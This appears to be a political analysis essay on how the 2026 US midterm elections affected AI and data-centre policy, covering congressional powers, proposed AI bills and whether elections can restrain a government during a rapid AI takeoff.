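If politicians anticipate voters' anger, some policies should change before an election. The clearest example was in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott had wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew in 2026 he said the state would stop issuing new permits for data centres. Campaigners found that it was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed in name only, and she won the election. Fear of voters changed Abbott's policy, or at least what he announced. If voters rejected him over data centres, the change came too late to save him.

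Congress did much less. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats wanted to postpone a recess until members passed AI safeguards. That month the Senate blocked a Republican senator's bill to require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems, according to Giella. The White House accord, which came five weeks before the election, may have been an attempt to reassure voters, but the July breach at Hugging Face and warnings from the heads of AI companies had already given the administration reasons to act.

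The outgoing Congress was busier after the vote. On 3 December, Trump signed a bipartisan law that requires new data centres to have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they cause or to build their own supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the White House presented the law partly as an answer to voters' worries about the cost of living. But the law also makes data centres easier to build, a month after voters in dozens of places restricted them. It gives opponents less time to challenge projects on environmental grounds and limits who can sue.

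Work on the law began before the election, though the election may have helped it pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes what appears to be the same bill, which senators introduced in September and advanced by 73 votes to 25 six days after the election.

The new chip rule is even weaker evidence that the election influenced policy. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for chips going to large data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies, and tightens restrictions on sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The rule followed weeks of reports about how Nvidia's chips were reaching China. Those reports began before the election and alarmed both parties.

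A Republican committee chairman released records on 19 November showing that the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers. The Straits Times article *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that four members of the outgoing Congress questioned Nvidia's top lawyer in private on 2 December. Legislators can investigate without a change of majority if the governing party is angry enough.

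Trump showed few signs of changing course. Within days of the election, he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres overseas, which more of them might do if local bans spread at home.

### What the new Congress can do, and when

The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, two months after the election. Democrats can then do some things alone but will need Republican votes for others. The table assumes Democrats hold 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats and all vote together.

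| Step | Votes it takes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena documents or witnesses | A majority of a committee | None |
| Reject a nominee | A majority of the Senate | None |
| Refuse money for a programme | A majority of either house | None |
| Pass an ordinary bill | 218 in the House and usually 60 in the Senate | 4 senators |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 31 representatives and 11 senators |
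| Remove the president | 218 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 11 senators |

If Democrats won all three open races, they would still need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. Before the election, Trump promised to be "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. The permitting law shows that large bipartisan majorities are possible. It won 73 votes in the Senate, more than enough to override a veto, but the president wanted that bill.

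Investigation is the power Congress can use most quickly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan inquiries into AI companies, chip exports, surveillance and the industry's ties to the White House. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that there will be a large number of subpoenas. Companies usually comply eventually, but a president's staff can hold out for a long time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021. The White House seems unlikely to cooperate, since it has said that some of the planned investigations might amount to "blatant criminality".

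Congress can also refuse to fund the government's AI programmes, but the first full-year budget that the new members write from the start will take effect in October 2027. Refusing funds would have little effect on the leading AI projects, whose money comes from investors and customers. If the government took over such a project, Congress would have much more control over its budget.

The power to reject nominees comes too late for people already in office. Clayton, for example, became director of national intelligence in August 2026. The new Senate can call him to testify about the Super Intelligence Force, but it can't dismiss him except by impeachment.

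### The new Congress's plans for AI

Democrats have many bills to choose from. The one most likely to attract Republicans is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in June 2026. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and accept independent audits. After the election Trahan began rewriting it, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the bill. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, so Congress and perhaps the public might learn that a takeoff was starting.

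Other proposals go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who disable those safeguards. Trump could veto such bills, but Sanders told NPR that Trump might still support them, because he is a good politician who "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

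Some of these bills would give more power to the president, whom elections are supposed to restrain. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary works for the president, so the president could misuse this power in the same way as the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. Requiring court approval would again make it safer.

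Democrats also disagree about who should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess AI failures quickly and advise the rest of Congress. That could be valuable in a takeoff if companies and officials gave the caucus the facts.

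States may act sooner. Democrats will have full control of six more state governments. Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centres in Texas, which accounts for about a quarter of the capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. A moratorium can slow the supply of computing power, but a state can't tell the president how to use existing models. Federal law might also block state action. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Republican legislator from Utah objecting to a proposal to block some state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

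### The midterms and the four premises

The first premise, that the decisive choices fall between elections, was only half true in this cycle. Every pre-election executive action listed above came within eleven months of the vote. In a slow enough takeoff, a midterm would give voters a similar chance to respond. But the executive took those actions, and the presidency was not on the ballot. The next presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the winner will take office on 20 January 2029.

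The case gives little support to the second premise, that a successor can't undo what the government has done. A later government could reverse almost every action in the table with a signature, a new rule or a vote. Exported chips are the main exception, because they are hard to retrieve once they reach a Chinese laboratory, even if an administration revokes the export licence. Nvidia said in November that it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China, but Reuters reported that a Chinese university on an American blacklist had bought some in October.

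The third premise, the fear of losing, applied differently to candidates and to the president. Abbott and other Republicans changed their position on data centres because they had to face voters. Trump, who can't run again, kept defending data centres. Before the election he said that Americans who preferred "crime-infested areas" and "squalor" should do without one. His party couldn't make him be more tactful, though it had good reason to want him to be.

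The government did not fulfil the fourth premise either. The election took place on time, officials counted the votes, and House Republicans chose Jim Jordan to lead them in the minority. This is reassuring about congressional elections, but it is weaker evidence about whether a defeated president would give up control of an AI project, because the election did not require Trump to leave office.

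An optimist could say that voters punished the government quickly. They took both houses of Congress from the president's party nine months after the war began, and the new majority can investigate him within another two months. Voters didn't need to understand AI, because their unhappiness about prices and the war was enough to let his opponents examine his AI policy too. On this reading, a government in a takeoff could lose its freedom to act because of almost anything that annoyed voters.

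On the pessimistic reading, voters punished the wrong people. Dozens of Republican legislators lost their seats, while the president, who directed the agencies, issued the orders and negotiated with the AI companies, kept his job. He also has less to fear from voters than he did in October, since he faces no more midterms and has only his party's chances in 2028 to consider. Subpoenas might restrain him by exposing what his administration does, but exposure would work mainly because his allies fear the 2028 election.

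The pessimists have the stronger case if the takeoff is short, and the optimists may have the stronger case if it is long. A six-month takeoff that began the day the new Congress first met would end in early July 2027, about three months before that Congress's first full budget took effect and sixteen months before the presidential election. In a two-year takeoff, Congress would have time to hold hearings, cut off funding and perhaps win over enough Republicans to override a veto, and voters would choose a new president before the takeoff ended.
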